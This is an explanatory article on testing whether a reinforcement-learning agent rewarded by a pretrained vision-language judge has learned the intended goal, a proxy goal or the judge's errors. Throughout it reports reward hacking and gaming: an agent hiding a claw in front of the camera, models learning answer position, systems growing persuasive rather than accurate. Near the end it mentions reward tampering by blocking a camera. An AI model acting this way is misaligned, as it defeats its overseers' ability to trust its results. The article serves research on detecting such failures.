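# Testing which goal an agent has learned when a pretrained model supplies its reward

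## The question, and the two errors that look alike

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Traditionally a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward, but for many tasks a good rule is hard to write. In recent years researchers have often used a pretrained model instead. Such a model has already learned from large amounts of text and images, and can judge from a picture or a video whether the agent did its task.

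In a simple example, a designer trains a simulated mouse to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In every training maze, the cheese is in the top-right corner. After each run, a pretrained model receives a video of the run and the question "Did the mouse reach the cheese?" The mouse gets a reward of 1 if the model outputs yes and 0 if it outputs no. After enough training, the mouse reaches the cheese nearly every time. Then the designer moves the cheese to the middle of the maze, and the mouse runs past it to the empty corner.

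The model that supplied the reward may have been responding to the mouse's position all along, in which case the mouse learned exactly what was rewarded. Or the reward may have been sound, and the mouse learned to head for the corner because doing so earned just as much reward in training. The mouse's run looks the same either way, but fixing the first error requires a better reward model, while fixing the second requires different training mazes.

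This mouse and its judge are an illustration, and any figures attached to them are invented, but the behaviour has been observed in an experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) modified a maze game from Procgen, a suite of video games with randomly generated levels, so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they later placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The game's own code supplied the correct reward, so the fault had to lie in what the agent had learned. When a pretrained model supplies the reward, we can't assume the reward is correct.

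The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into its next action, and training works by changing it. A trajectory is the record of one run, and the return is the total reward over that run, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. A level is one concrete instance of an environment, such as one maze layout. The training distribution is the range of levels the agent meets in training and how often each kind appears. Distribution shift means that the agent now faces levels from a different range. Moving the cheese is a modest shift because the walls, the mouse and the cheese look the same, and only the regularity in the cheese's position is lost.

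In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use "goal" to describe behaviour. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as doing that task well in that setting. The agent need not represent the goal internally or want to reach it. The intended goal is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, here reaching the cheese. A proxy goal is another goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in some new environments, here reaching the top-right corner.

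### Bad rewards, wrong goals and lost competence

Reward misspecification means that the reward itself favours behaviour the designer does not want. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that was trained through human approval to grab a ball with a claw. The agent instead put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, so the supervisors rewarded it. A pretrained model given the same camera image could make the same mistake.

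In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that earns little reward there because it capably pursues what appears to be a different reward. In a capability failure, the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal.

Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, largely by following an expert bot that knew the order. When the experimenters flipped its view vertically, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and did far worse than an agent acting at random. It kept collecting penalties even though it could observe its past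 rewards.

The two papers define goal misgeneralization slightly differently. Langosco and colleagues require goal-directed behaviour and a low reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new environment, meaning that a little further tuning would get it there much faster than learning from scratch. Suppose the cheese is now behind a kind of door that the mouse has never learned to open, and the mouse goes to the corner. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would count it as a capability failure. The stricter definition is safer for experiments, because a mouse that could not have reached the cheese gives poor evidence about whether it was pursuing it.

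Misspecification and misgeneralization are hard to tell apart. Langosco and colleagues note that a designer who rewards a proxy by mistake can get much the same failure as misgeneralization, where the agent does well in training and then fails in new conditions. They separate the two by checking how the unwanted behaviour scores on the reward, since it scores well if the reward was misspecified and badly if the agent misgeneralized. Shah and colleagues instead ask whether the feedback was incorrect, or correct but compatible with more than one goal.

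These two tests usually agree, but they can disagree when the judge is a pretrained model. Suppose the judge answers yes whenever the mouse stands in the top-right corner, whether or not the cheese is there. As long as the cheese is in that corner, every answer is correct. If the mouse later runs to the corner when it is empty, Shah and colleagues' account, taken literally, classifies the failure as goal misgeneralization, because the training feedback was ambiguous but contained no errors. Langosco and colleagues' test classifies it as a misspecified reward, because the judge would give that run a score of 1. The choice of label matters less than the practical problem that correct answers in training are no evidence of how the judge would treat an empty corner, so someone has to check.

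Shah and colleagues also discuss a real case they could not settle. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They speculated that training had consisted mostly of innocent questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first and may well have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was at fault. One of the model's creators guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy. Shah and colleagues had no way to find out how the raters would have scored that answer during training. When an unchanged pretrained model supplies the reward, an experimenter can find out by having it score the answer again.

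### What a pretrained judge does

A judge here is a pretrained language model or vision-language model (which takes in images as well as text) whose verdict or score is used as reward, evaluation, or both. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods for robots alone by what each one assesses, such as whether the task is done, how far along it is, or which of two attempts is better. Three forms of judge are especially common.

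The simplest measures how well an image matches a sentence. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into vectors in such a way that matching pairs point in similar directions. Their basic reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

R(s) = (t · v(s)) / (‖t‖ ‖v(s)‖)

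Here t is the vector for the task description and v(s) is the vector for an image of the state s. A simulated humanoid learned to kneel when the task description was "a humanoid robot kneeling". The output is a number for each image, so judging success or failure requires adding a threshold.

Other judges answer a yes/no question about a video. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) tuned a model on human labels, then showed it short clips with questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) skip the tuning and have an off-the-shelf model answer 1 or 0 about one well-chosen frame, with reference images beside it. They argue that these models are good at answering questions about images but not at putting an exact number on progress. The mouse's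 judge also answers a yes/no question.

A preference judge compares two attempts. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, showed a model pairs of single images, asked which came closer to the goal, and fitted a separate reward function r to the answers. They assumed the probability of preferring attempt A to attempt B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), so a larger gap in reward makes the choice more certain. They chose comparisons because raw scores from such models can be noisy and inconsistent. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, extend the comparison to two whole trajectories, and their model also estimates progress and success. A preference alone ranks two runs but does not show whether either mouse reached the cheese.

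A judge of any form can supply the reward from which a policy learns or grade policies afterwards, and Du and colleagues name both uses. Errors in the reward affect what the agent learns, while errors in the grading affect only the record of what it did. If one judge does both jobs, its mistakes can go unnoticed. A judge that mistakes reaching the corner for success will reward the mouse for going there in training and then grade the same behaviour as a success, so the experiment can appear to have worked. A judge can also mistake success for failure. If the mouse reaches the cheese in a maze with unfamiliar colours but the judge wrongly classifies the result as a failure, the researcher may investigate a goal failure that never happened. The experiment therefore needs a measure of true success, meaning success at the intended goal, taken from the simulator's state or from careful human labels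 and never from the judge.

### Why a better judge may not be enough

Pretrained models are appealing as judges because they can apply to a broad range of situations. Du and colleagues point out that reward models built for one task are often accurate only in the narrow conditions of their training data, whereas a model with a general understanding of "picking up a block" should recognize the act against a new background or with a different robot. Their own detectors beat purpose-built ones on unfamiliar instructions and altered scenes. Larger models also seem to make better judges. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* that larger models gave more accurate rewards, which produced more capable agents. Rocamonde and colleagues could teach their humanoid its poses only with the largest CLIP model publicly available at the time. A judge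 that can recognize cheese anywhere in a maze therefore seems like a way to correct a mouse that has learned to run to corners instead.

Recent work on robots gives more reason to doubt the rewards themselves. *Position* (2026) argues that current reward models rely on general pretraining in place of examples of failure, and describes three leading models whose rewards kept rising through videos of robots failing. *RoboReward* (2026) reports large, uneven gaps across robots and scenes, even for the strongest general models. The survey by Liang and colleagues also cites an experiment called CriticHack, in which training against a frozen learned reward could raise both the success rate and the number of wrong-object failures.

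Even if all this were fixed and the judge never erred, the reward would not determine the mouse's goal. The cheese is in the top-right corner of every training maze, so a policy that seeks the cheese and one that seeks the corner both receive a reward of 1 on every successful run, and their expected returns are equal. Whatever information the judge has about cheese, the mouse receives only a yes or no, which is the same for both policies. A finer-grained reward based on distance to the cheese would not help either, because in these mazes that is also the distance to the corner.

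Which goal an agent learns depends partly on chance, such as the network's random starting weights, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to pick up some patterns more readily than others. The outcome is difficult to predict. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, which matched the original target's colour but not its shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of maze tasks and found that shape tended to matter more than colour. The two studies used different objects, networks and training, so their results do not contradict each other, but a designer who had seen only one result could easily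 have predicted the other wrongly.

Training levels in which the two goals diverge give the agent something to learn from, and in another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a small share of them made a large difference. An experimenter can vary the choice of levels without changing the reward.

### The test in four steps

The experiment begins by freezing the judge, which means keeping its weights, prompt, input format, decoding (the procedure that turns the model's output probabilities into an answer) and pass threshold the same throughout. If the prompt changed between one mouse and the next, a difference in their behaviour might come from a change in the reward rather than from the mazes.

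Next, the experimenter trains several agents on different mixtures of levels. In a distinguishing level, pursuing the proxy goal means failing at the intended goal, as in a maze with the cheese far from the top-right corner. The training mix, α, is the share of distinguishing levels in training. The original mouse trained with α = 0. Another might train with α = 0.1, with the cheese far from that corner in one maze out of ten.

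The trained agents then run, with learning switched off, in held-out environments, which are sets of levels not used in training. These must include distinguishing levels, or the cheese will again be in the corner. The simulator records where each mouse went, and therefore whether it actually succeeded.

Finally, the frozen judge grades those held-out runs, and the experimenter compares its grades with the simulator's record. The false-pass rate, f, is the share of true failures that the judge calls successes, and the miss rate, m, is the share of true successes that it calls failures. Suppose 50 of 200 held-out runs reach the cheese. If the judge passes 30 of the 150 failures and rejects 5 of the 50 successes, then f = 0.2 and m = 0.1. Anyone relying on the judge alone would count 75 successes instead of 50.

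## What each explanation predicts in a new environment

Suppose the mouse enters a maze with the cheese near the bottom-left corner. There are four possible explanations for what it does next. If it learned to find cheese, as intended, it will look for the cheese. If it learned the judge's criterion, it will seek whatever the judge passes, including anything the judge passes by mistake. If it learned the proxy goal, it will head for the top-right corner. If it lost its competence, it will wander or get stuck. For each run, an experimenter can record whether the mouse reached the cheese, what verdict the judge gave, and whether the mouse reached the top-right corner. The table shows the results each explanation predicts in a level that distinguishes between them.

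| What the mouse learned | True success | Judge's verdict | Reaches the top-right corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | High | Mostly pass, unless the judge often misses real successes | Rarely |
| The judge's criterion, errors included | High only where the cheese is the easiest way to earn a pass | Mostly pass | Often if the judge passes an empty corner, otherwise rarely |
| The proxy goal | Low | Fail if the judge notices that the cheese is missing, pass if it does not | Nearly always |
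| Nothing that still works here (lost competence) | Low | Mostly fail, apart from false passes | Rarely |

A mouse heading for the corner will sometimes run into the cheese by accident, so the predicted rate is low but not zero. Langosco and colleagues allowed for such accidents in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent was meant to collect a coin but learned to run to the end of the level. They estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin would still hit it, and used that rate as a baseline.

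Richard Ngo's 2022 essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* has a similar list of what a policy may do in a new environment: behave incompetently, behave well, behave badly while scoring high on the original reward, or behave badly while scoring low on it. The table adds a column for true success because a pretrained judge can also mark a mouse that reached the cheese as a failure.

A wrong goal can look like lost competence if the experimenter hasn't thought to check for that goal. A mouse that keeps stopping beside a certain wall might be stuck, or it might have learned to go to that wall. Langosco and colleagues tried a formal test on a small grid. They calculated how probable a path would be for an agent heading to some square, averaged over all the squares it could be heading to, and compared that with the path's probability under a mixture of arbitrary rules with no goal. The test gave a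 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed both to a policy that went to the goal's old location and to one that found the goal wherever it was. It gave 0.07 to a policy that had memorized one route and behaved randomly elsewhere. The test therefore detects competence but can't show whether the goal is the right one, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

### Telling the judge's criterion from the proxy goal

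Agents learn their judges' criteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which AI systems trained with feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people grading them, but not more accurate. There is also recent evidence that agents can learn a proxy from error-free feedback. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes language models trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every training example was factually and logically correct, but the models learned to choose answers by position.

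In the maze, the two kinds of learning are hard to tell apart if the judge passes an empty corner. A mouse that learned the proxy goal goes to the corner and earns a pass, and a mouse that learned the judge's criterion can do the same. Neither reaches the cheese, so the two mice match in every column of the table, and running them through more mazes of this kind will not distinguish them.

The experimenter needs a state that the judge wrongly passes but that doesn't complete the proxy goal. Suppose the judge misclassifies a yellow sponge as cheese. The experimenter can build a maze with the sponge close to the start, and the cheese and the top-right corner both far away. A mouse that learned the judge's criterion should go to the sponge, the quickest way to a pass, while a mouse that learned the proxy goal should still run to the corner. The cheese has to be farther away than the sponge because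 the judge passes cheese too, so a mouse seeking a pass would otherwise have no reason to choose the sponge.

A mouse that learned to find cheese might still visit the sponge because it sees poorly and mistakes the sponge for cheese. If a second mouse, trained on the simulator's correct reward, also goes to the sponge, the judge need not be responsible. A mouse that ignores the sponge is also weak evidence if no sponge appeared in training, because the mouse had no chance to learn that the judge rewards sponges. The probe works best with a kind of mistake that the judge actually rewarded during training.

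Sometimes both explanations will apply. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalize badly from it. If the judge wrongly rewarded sponges in a few training mazes, the mouse might learn to approach anything yellow. In a new maze, it could then run to a yellow lamp that the judge would not reward.

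### Splitting the lost return

The following notation expresses how much the mouse loses in the new mazes and how much of that loss the judge would reward. Let V(π) be the expected true return of a policy π in the new environment. If reaching the cheese is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, without discounting, V(π) is the share of runs that reach the cheese. Let π\* be the policy with the highest true return, π the trained mouse, and π_J a policy that earns the highest expected reward from the judge in the new mazes. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about fixing misgeneralization in the game of that name, uses similar notation for a policy that maximizes a given reward over a given set of environments. Because π_J is defined over the new mazes, it may differ from the best policy for the same judge in training.

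The loss then splits into two parts:

V(π\*) − V(π) = [V(π\*) − V(π_J)] + [V(π_J) − V(π)]

The first bracket, which can be called the judge gap, is the true return lost by optimizing the judge perfectly instead of the intended goal. It can't be negative, because no policy has a higher true return than π\*. If the judge makes no errors in the new mazes, the gap is zero.

A judge can have a large gap even if it makes few errors. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a general bound on the loss from optimizing an imperfect stand-in for an objective. Applied to policies, with V_J(π) for the reward that the judge is expected to give policy π, it becomes:

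V(π\*) − V(π_J) ≤ min over π of {[V(π\*) − V(π)] + [V(π) − V_J(π)]} + max over π of [V_J(π) − V(π)]

The minimum is small as long as the judge gives a fair score to at least one policy that is nearly the best. The maximum is the judge's largest overestimate of any policy. A single large overestimate can produce a large judge gap because optimization will find it. For example, a judge might correctly grade runs that end on 99 of a maze's 100 squares but wrongly pass runs that end on the remaining one, an empty square beside the start. The quickest way to earn a pass is to stop there every time, so π_J never reaches the cheese and the judge gap is 1. This failure would be hard to predict from the judge's average accuracy.

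The second bracket, or learning gap, compares the true return of π_J with that of the trained mouse. It is positive when the judge still favours the cheese but the mouse runs to the corner, and when the mouse gets lost. The gap does not distinguish between these problems, although they need different remedies. Ngo and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world changes and a learned model of reward. Better predictions about the world would probably make the agent less clumsy, but if its reward model were systematically biased, they could make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

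The learning gap can be negative. In an invented example, π\* reaches the cheese in every run, π_J in 20% of runs, and the trained mouse in 70%. The total loss is 0.3, the sum of a judge gap of 0.8 and a learning gap of −0.5. This could happen if the judge was accurate in training, so that the mouse learned to find cheese, but gives high reward to some runs that miss the cheese in the new mazes. The mouse does better than π_J because it has not learned to exploit these new errors.

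The split between the judge gap and the learning gap also depends on which policy the experimenter chooses as π_J when several are optimal for the judge. Suppose the judge passes both the cheese and the empty corner, and both are equally far from the start. Always going to the cheese and always going to the corner are then both optimal for the judge. For a corner-seeking mouse, the judge gap is 0 and the learning gap is 1 if π_J is the cheese-seeking policy, but the judge gap is 1 and the learning gap is 0 if π_J is the corner-seeking policy. Yes/no judges will produce many such ties, so an experimenter should calculate the split for both the best and the worst true return among the policies that are optimal for the judge.

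Even with ties settled, the split does not show what caused the failure. The identity comes from subtracting V(π_J) and adding it back, so it holds for any policy, however it was produced. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, for example, the game's code supplied the reward. An experimenter could add a pretrained judge after training, find that it accepts empty corners, and calculate a large judge gap, even though the judge had no part in training the mouse.

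Replacing the judge with a perfect one could help by less than the judge gap, or even make the mouse perform worse. A perfect judge makes π_J as good as π\*, but a real mouse has limited experience and might not learn the optimal policy. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work by Singh and others, who observed that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more true reward when they train on a proxy.

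### Errors the mouse never met

The judge affects the mouse only through the rewards it gives. As Shah and colleagues note, many reinforcement learning algorithms train on records of a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The algorithm calculates its updates from these records, which do not include rewards the judge would have given in states the mouse never visited.

Suppose one judge rewards a run only if the mouse reaches the cheese, and another rewards any run that ends in the top-right corner. With α = 0, the cheese is in that corner in every training maze, so the two judges give identical rewards throughout training. If each judge's rewards train one mouse, and both mice start with the same network weights and the same sequence of random choices, the trained mice will be identical and will behave the same way when the cheese moves. The judges would now reward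 a run to the empty corner differently, but that difference can't explain the mice's behaviour. The explanation has to come from the training mazes and the inductive bias of the network and its training method.

This argument applies only to states that the judge never scored in training, and a training run covers far more states than the finished mouse visits. Early in training, the mouse enters dead ends and stops in odd places, and the judge grades those runs too. If it passes some of them by mistake, those errors are part of the training data and may affect what the mouse learns. The experimenter should therefore save the graded training runs and compare all the verdicts with the simulator's record, including those from early runs.

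Whether a judge's error affects training also depends on the training mix. Suppose the experimenter keeps the corner-checking judge but raises α to 0.1, so that one maze in ten has its cheese elsewhere. These mazes are supposed to teach the mouse that the corner is not the goal, but the exploring mouse will sometimes reach an empty corner, and the judge will reward it. The judge has the same weights, prompt and threshold as at α = 0, where this error had no influence.

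The mouse and the judge may also make the same mistake in a state that neither encountered in training. The mouse did not necessarily learn this mistake from the judge, since both are neural networks and each might have come to rely on position or colour independently. To support the claim that it did, the experimenter needs to find rewards in the training record that could have produced the mistake.

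If training continues in the new environment, the judge's verdicts there become part of the training data. Shah and colleagues show how continued learning can change a goal in a small world where an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer remain. The agent never stops learning, so all its past experience counts as training data. At first, it earns more reward as it gets better at chopping. Then it becomes good enough to clear nearly all the trees, and for a long time it earns almost nothing before it learns to chop sustainably. The reward is correct, so further training eventually corrects the behaviour. A judge that counts an empty corner as a success would instead keep rewarding the mouse for going there.

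Further training with good feedback can also undo a learned proxy. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, continued training on unbiased questions reversed the models' shift towards answer position, though unevenly. Learning therefore stays switched off in the held-out tests, which would otherwise measure a mixture of what the agent learned before and what it learns during the test.

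Agents that consult the judge while acting are another exception. If the mouse planned its route by imagining several runs and checking which ones the judge would pass, the judge's mistakes in the new maze would directly affect where the mouse went. The mouse in this example doesn't plan this way, and after training the judge only grades its runs.

### Whether asking the judge settles the matter

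The definitions can also give the two identical mice different labels. When both mice run to an empty corner, the corner-checking judge passes its mouse and the cheese-checking judge fails the other. Langosco and colleagues' test looks at how the unwanted behaviour scores on the reward, so by that test the first mouse has a misspecified reward and the second has misgeneralized. Yet the mice have the same weights and received the same rewards. Their labels differ because of verdicts given after training, which had no effect on either mouse.

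Ngo recognizes this problem. Sorting failures by their score on the original reward means evaluating that reward in the new environment. He considers this reasonable if the environments are similar or the reward is general, but after a large shift there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward, even for human evaluators. He therefore refines the classification by asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the bad behaviour. If correcting a few rewards would have been enough, the rewards were at fault. If the agent's inductive bias was so strong that changing the rewards to prevent the behaviour would have been very difficult, the failure is closer to misgeneralization. Ngo calls this only a rough classification, because rewards and inductive biases both contribute to every action.

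His refinement correctly gives the two identical mice the same diagnosis. Neither judge made an error in training, so there are no wrong rewards to correct. The mouse that trained at α = 0.1 with the corner-checking judge did receive wrong rewards, namely the passes at empty corners. An experimenter can test whether correcting them would change the mouse's goal.

Shah and colleagues could not classify InstructGPT's theft advice because nobody can recover the human raters' original judgments. The advice counts as misgeneralization only if the raters would have preferred a polite refusal at the time of training. Asking them again years later might not help, since they may have changed their minds or forgotten how they applied the instructions.

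A frozen judge avoids this problem. The experimenter can show it a run to the empty corner and a run to the cheese in the same maze, and it will grade them as it would have during training. If the judge samples its answers, the experimenter can repeat each question many times. A judge that passes the run to the empty corner in 60% of repetitions is inconsistent, much as the raters may have been, but the experimenter can measure that inconsistency.

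Some of the possible results are easy to interpret. If the judge passes the cheese run and fails the corner run, its reward favours the intended goal in the new maze, and the corner-seeking mouse has misgeneralized. If it passes the corner run and fails the cheese run, the reward favours the proxy. If it passes both, the definitions again give different answers. Langosco and colleagues' test points to misspecification because the corner run scores highly, but the cheese run scores just as well. If the judge fails both, the mouse appears to have misgeneralized because the corner run scores poorly, although a mouse that found the cheese would have scored no better.

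The judge's answer may also mean little if the maze is unfamiliar enough. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to new conditions, warns that a learned reward function can assign arbitrary or misleading values to states outside its training data. A judge that passes a run to an empty corner under strange lighting might be reacting to the lighting, and might fail the same run in a familiar maze. Its verdict, though repeatable, is therefore poor evidence that it applies a general rule about corners.

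Tampering is harder still to classify, because the agent can interfere with the video the judge receives while the judge's weights and prompt stay fixed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization, while Ngo puts it in a category of its own. The mouse has no access to its camera, but a robot might block one. The frozen judge's verdict would then depend on whether the experimenter showed it the altered video or a clean recording.

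If the experimenter first states a definition, asking the frozen judge about the new runs can therefore settle which label that definition assigns. To find out whether bad rewards contributed to the behaviour, it is more useful to examine the saved training runs. If the simulator's record shows that the judge passed failures there, the experimenter can correct those rewards and train new mice from several random starting points. If the new mice still run to the corner about as often, the judge's errors were probably not needed to produce the behaviour. If most of them now go to the cheese, the errors contributed to the behaviour.

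## Choosing a judge and keeping it fixed during training

Correcting old rewards and asking the judge to grade new runs are informative only if the judge applies the same rule throughout the experiment. The experimenter sets that rule by choosing a pretrained model, the input it receives, and how its output, which is either similarities or text, becomes a reward.

### From model output to reward

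Rewards based on CLIP start from the cosine similarity given earlier, which equals t · v(s) when the description's vector t and the image's vector v(s) are both scaled to length 1. The experimenter computes t once. As the agent acts, the program stores its images and regularly passes batches of them through CLIP's image encoder to compute their rewards.

Everything in the image can affect this number, including wall colours and other details that have nothing to do with the task. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to remove some of these influences with a method they call goal-baseline regularization. It uses a second description, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. For the kneeling humanoid, the baseline was "a humanoid robot". Let b be the baseline's vector, also scaled to length 1, and let u(s) be the point closest to v(s) on the straight line through b and t. The reward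 becomes:

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖w u(s) + (1 − w) v(s) − t‖²

The number w, between 0 and 1, sets the regularization strength. At w = 0 the formula reduces to the plain cosine, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 t · v(s). At w = 1, only the image's position along the line from baseline to goal affects the reward. For the mouse, the baseline might be "a mouse in a maze" and the goal "a mouse touching cheese in a maze". The line between them may leave out something relevant, so Rocamonde and colleagues tuned w and found most intermediate values better than 0 or 1.

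Both versions give a score, not a verdict. Baumli and colleagues obtained a verdict by comparing the image with the goal description and with descriptions of other goals:

P(goal) = e^(t · v(s)/τ) / Σ e^(t′ · v(s)/τ)

The sum runs over all the descriptions t′, including the goal's own, and a smaller τ gives more weight to the best match. The reward is 1 if P(goal) exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore depends on the alternative descriptions. For example, an image of a mouse near some cheese might match "a mouse touching cheese" much better than "an empty maze" but no better than "a mouse looking at cheese". Baumli and colleagues drew the alternatives at random and kept the same ones throughout training, so that the same image would always get the same reward.

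A judge that answers a question about a video needs a different procedure. In the main experiments of *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a program takes five evenly spaced frames from each finished run and sends them with the task instruction to Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model whose weights anyone can download. The prompt tells the model to output only 1 for success or 0 for failure. With random sampling turned off, the model outputs the more probable character, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 if 1 and 0 are the only likely outputs. An experimenter who can read the probabilities could instead pass a run only when the probability of 1 is at least 0.9, which would reduce false passes but increase misses.

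Many simulators end a run as soon as the task is complete, which gives the agent information about true success even when a judge supplies the reward. Gumbsch and colleagues prevented this by letting every run continue to its time limit, and the mouse's runs should too. Baumli and colleagues ended a run when the judge gave a reward, which also keeps that information from the agent, but a false pass then ends the run before the agent can reach the real goal.

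### Dense and binary rewards

A binary reward tells the mouse only whether the run succeeded. A dense reward gives feedback along the way. For example, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained a video-language model to explain what has changed at each step and to estimate progress, p_t, on a scale from −100 to 100. The reward is:

r_t = ψ · clip(p_t, −c, c)

Here clip cuts off estimates beyond ±c, and ψ sets the scale. This helps an agent that starts with random movements and might otherwise never earn a reward. Liu and colleagues favour yes/no judgments but found that binary rewards alone made learning too slow, so they added a dense bonus for resembling a generated video of the task being done. Without the judge, the bonus could give high reward to a robot that copied the expert's arm movements but failed to move the object.

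Binary rewards are easier to interpret in a goal test than dense ones, because the experimenter can compare each verdict with the simulator's record and calculate the false-pass and miss rates. If the mouse stops in an empty corner and receives a progress score of 60, it is unclear whether the score is wrong. A dense bonus can also introduce the proxy goal. If all the example videos show a mouse running to the top-right corner, a bonus for resembling them may reward that route even when the cheese is elsewhere.

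One binary reward at the end of each run is therefore better if the mouse finds the cheese by chance often enough to learn. In larger mazes it may not, and a dense reward may be necessary. The experimenter should then freeze every part of the dense reward, including any bonus, and decide before training what score counts as a pass.

### What to freeze and record

The table lists the settings that make up a judge, with evidence that changing them can change the reward or what the agent learns.

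| Setting | What to keep the same and record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact weights and software version | Robots in Liu and colleagues' tests learned much better with GPT-5.5 as judge than with a smaller open model |
| Prompt | The full text, any baseline or alternative descriptions, and any reference images | On one faucet task, Liu and colleagues' judge was 100% accurate with reference images and 42% accurate without them |
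| Camera and rendering | Position, resolution, textures and lighting | Realistic textures raised the success of Rocamonde and colleagues' kneeling humanoid from 36% to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100% |
| Frame sampling | The number of frames and the rule for choosing them | Gumbsch and colleagues trained better policies with five frames than with the full video or the last frame alone |
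| Decoding | Sampling settings and the rule for reading the answer | With sampling on, the same video can pass once and fail the next time |
| Threshold | The value, and how the program treats ties | A higher threshold gives fewer false passes and more misses |

The judge can use a different camera from the agent's. Gumbsch and colleagues gave their judge larger images than the policy received, and always from a third-person view. Their judge could therefore respond to details that the policy could not detect, so the experimenter should record both sets of images. For every graded run, the log should also contain the judge's raw output, the verdict, the date and the simulator's record of what happened.

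Tuning the prompt is reasonable, but it must finish before training starts. Gumbsch and colleagues automated the tuning by having a second model repeatedly rewrite the instruction and keeping the versions that best matched the labels on clips from a few demonstrations. On a task of placing a can in a container, the best rewrite cut false passes from 26.1% to 0% but raised misses from 0% to 31.2%.

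Some of the rewritten prompts relied on incidental details. One prompt for a box-closing task counted the box as closed only if it was also off the table. Another, for pushing a mug under a coffee machine, required a visible green dot. If every demonstration showed cheese in the top-right corner, the same method could produce a prompt about the corner rather than the cheese. The clips for tuning the mouse's judge should therefore include cheese in other places and runs to an empty corner, but no levels from the held-out test.

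Hosted models are harder to freeze, because a provider can change one without changing its name. Liu and colleagues sent all their main queries to GPT-5.5, which runs on its provider's computers. Suppose an experimenter trains the α = 0 mice in March and the α = 0.1 mice in May, and the provider updates the model in April. If the May mice go to the cheese more often, the cause could be the new mazes or the new judge, and the experimenter can't tell which from the mice's behaviour. The experimenter also can't use the March judge to grade a new run, because that model is no longer available.

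Running an open-weight model on one's own computers avoids this problem. An experimenter who needs a hosted model can request a fixed, dated version and train all the mixes during the same period, so that any update affects them alike. The experimenter can also have the judge regrade the same saved videos every day. If the verdicts shift more than they did in repeated grading on the first day, something has changed, and the affected mice need retraining. Stable verdicts are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since an update might affect only videos outside the saved set.

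### How early studies checked their judges

Before training on a judge's rewards, an experimenter needs some evidence that they are good. Rocamonde and colleagues used three kinds of check in 2023. The most direct was to train a policy on CLIP's reward and score it on the simulator's true reward, where one existed, but this requires a full training run.

They also compared reward functions without training a policy, using a measure called EPIC distance. For tasks where a state either meets the goal or does not, it simplifies to:

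D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's reward and the true reward of 1 or 0. A distance of 0 means a perfect positive correlation, and a distance of 1 means a perfect negative one. The correlation depends on which states the experimenter includes, so a judge can have a small EPIC distance on a collection of ordinary images and still be wrong about the states that an agent later learns to reach.

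For the humanoid's poses, which had no true reward, one of the researchers watched 100 runs per task and counted a run as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time steps. The humanoid succeeded in every run on five of the eight tasks. It managed "hands on hips" in 64% of runs and never succeeded at standing on one leg or crossing its arms. Rocamonde and colleagues suspected that CLIP could not distinguish the two arm poses from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet might make standing on one leg impossible. A low success rate can therefore come from the judge or from the task itself.

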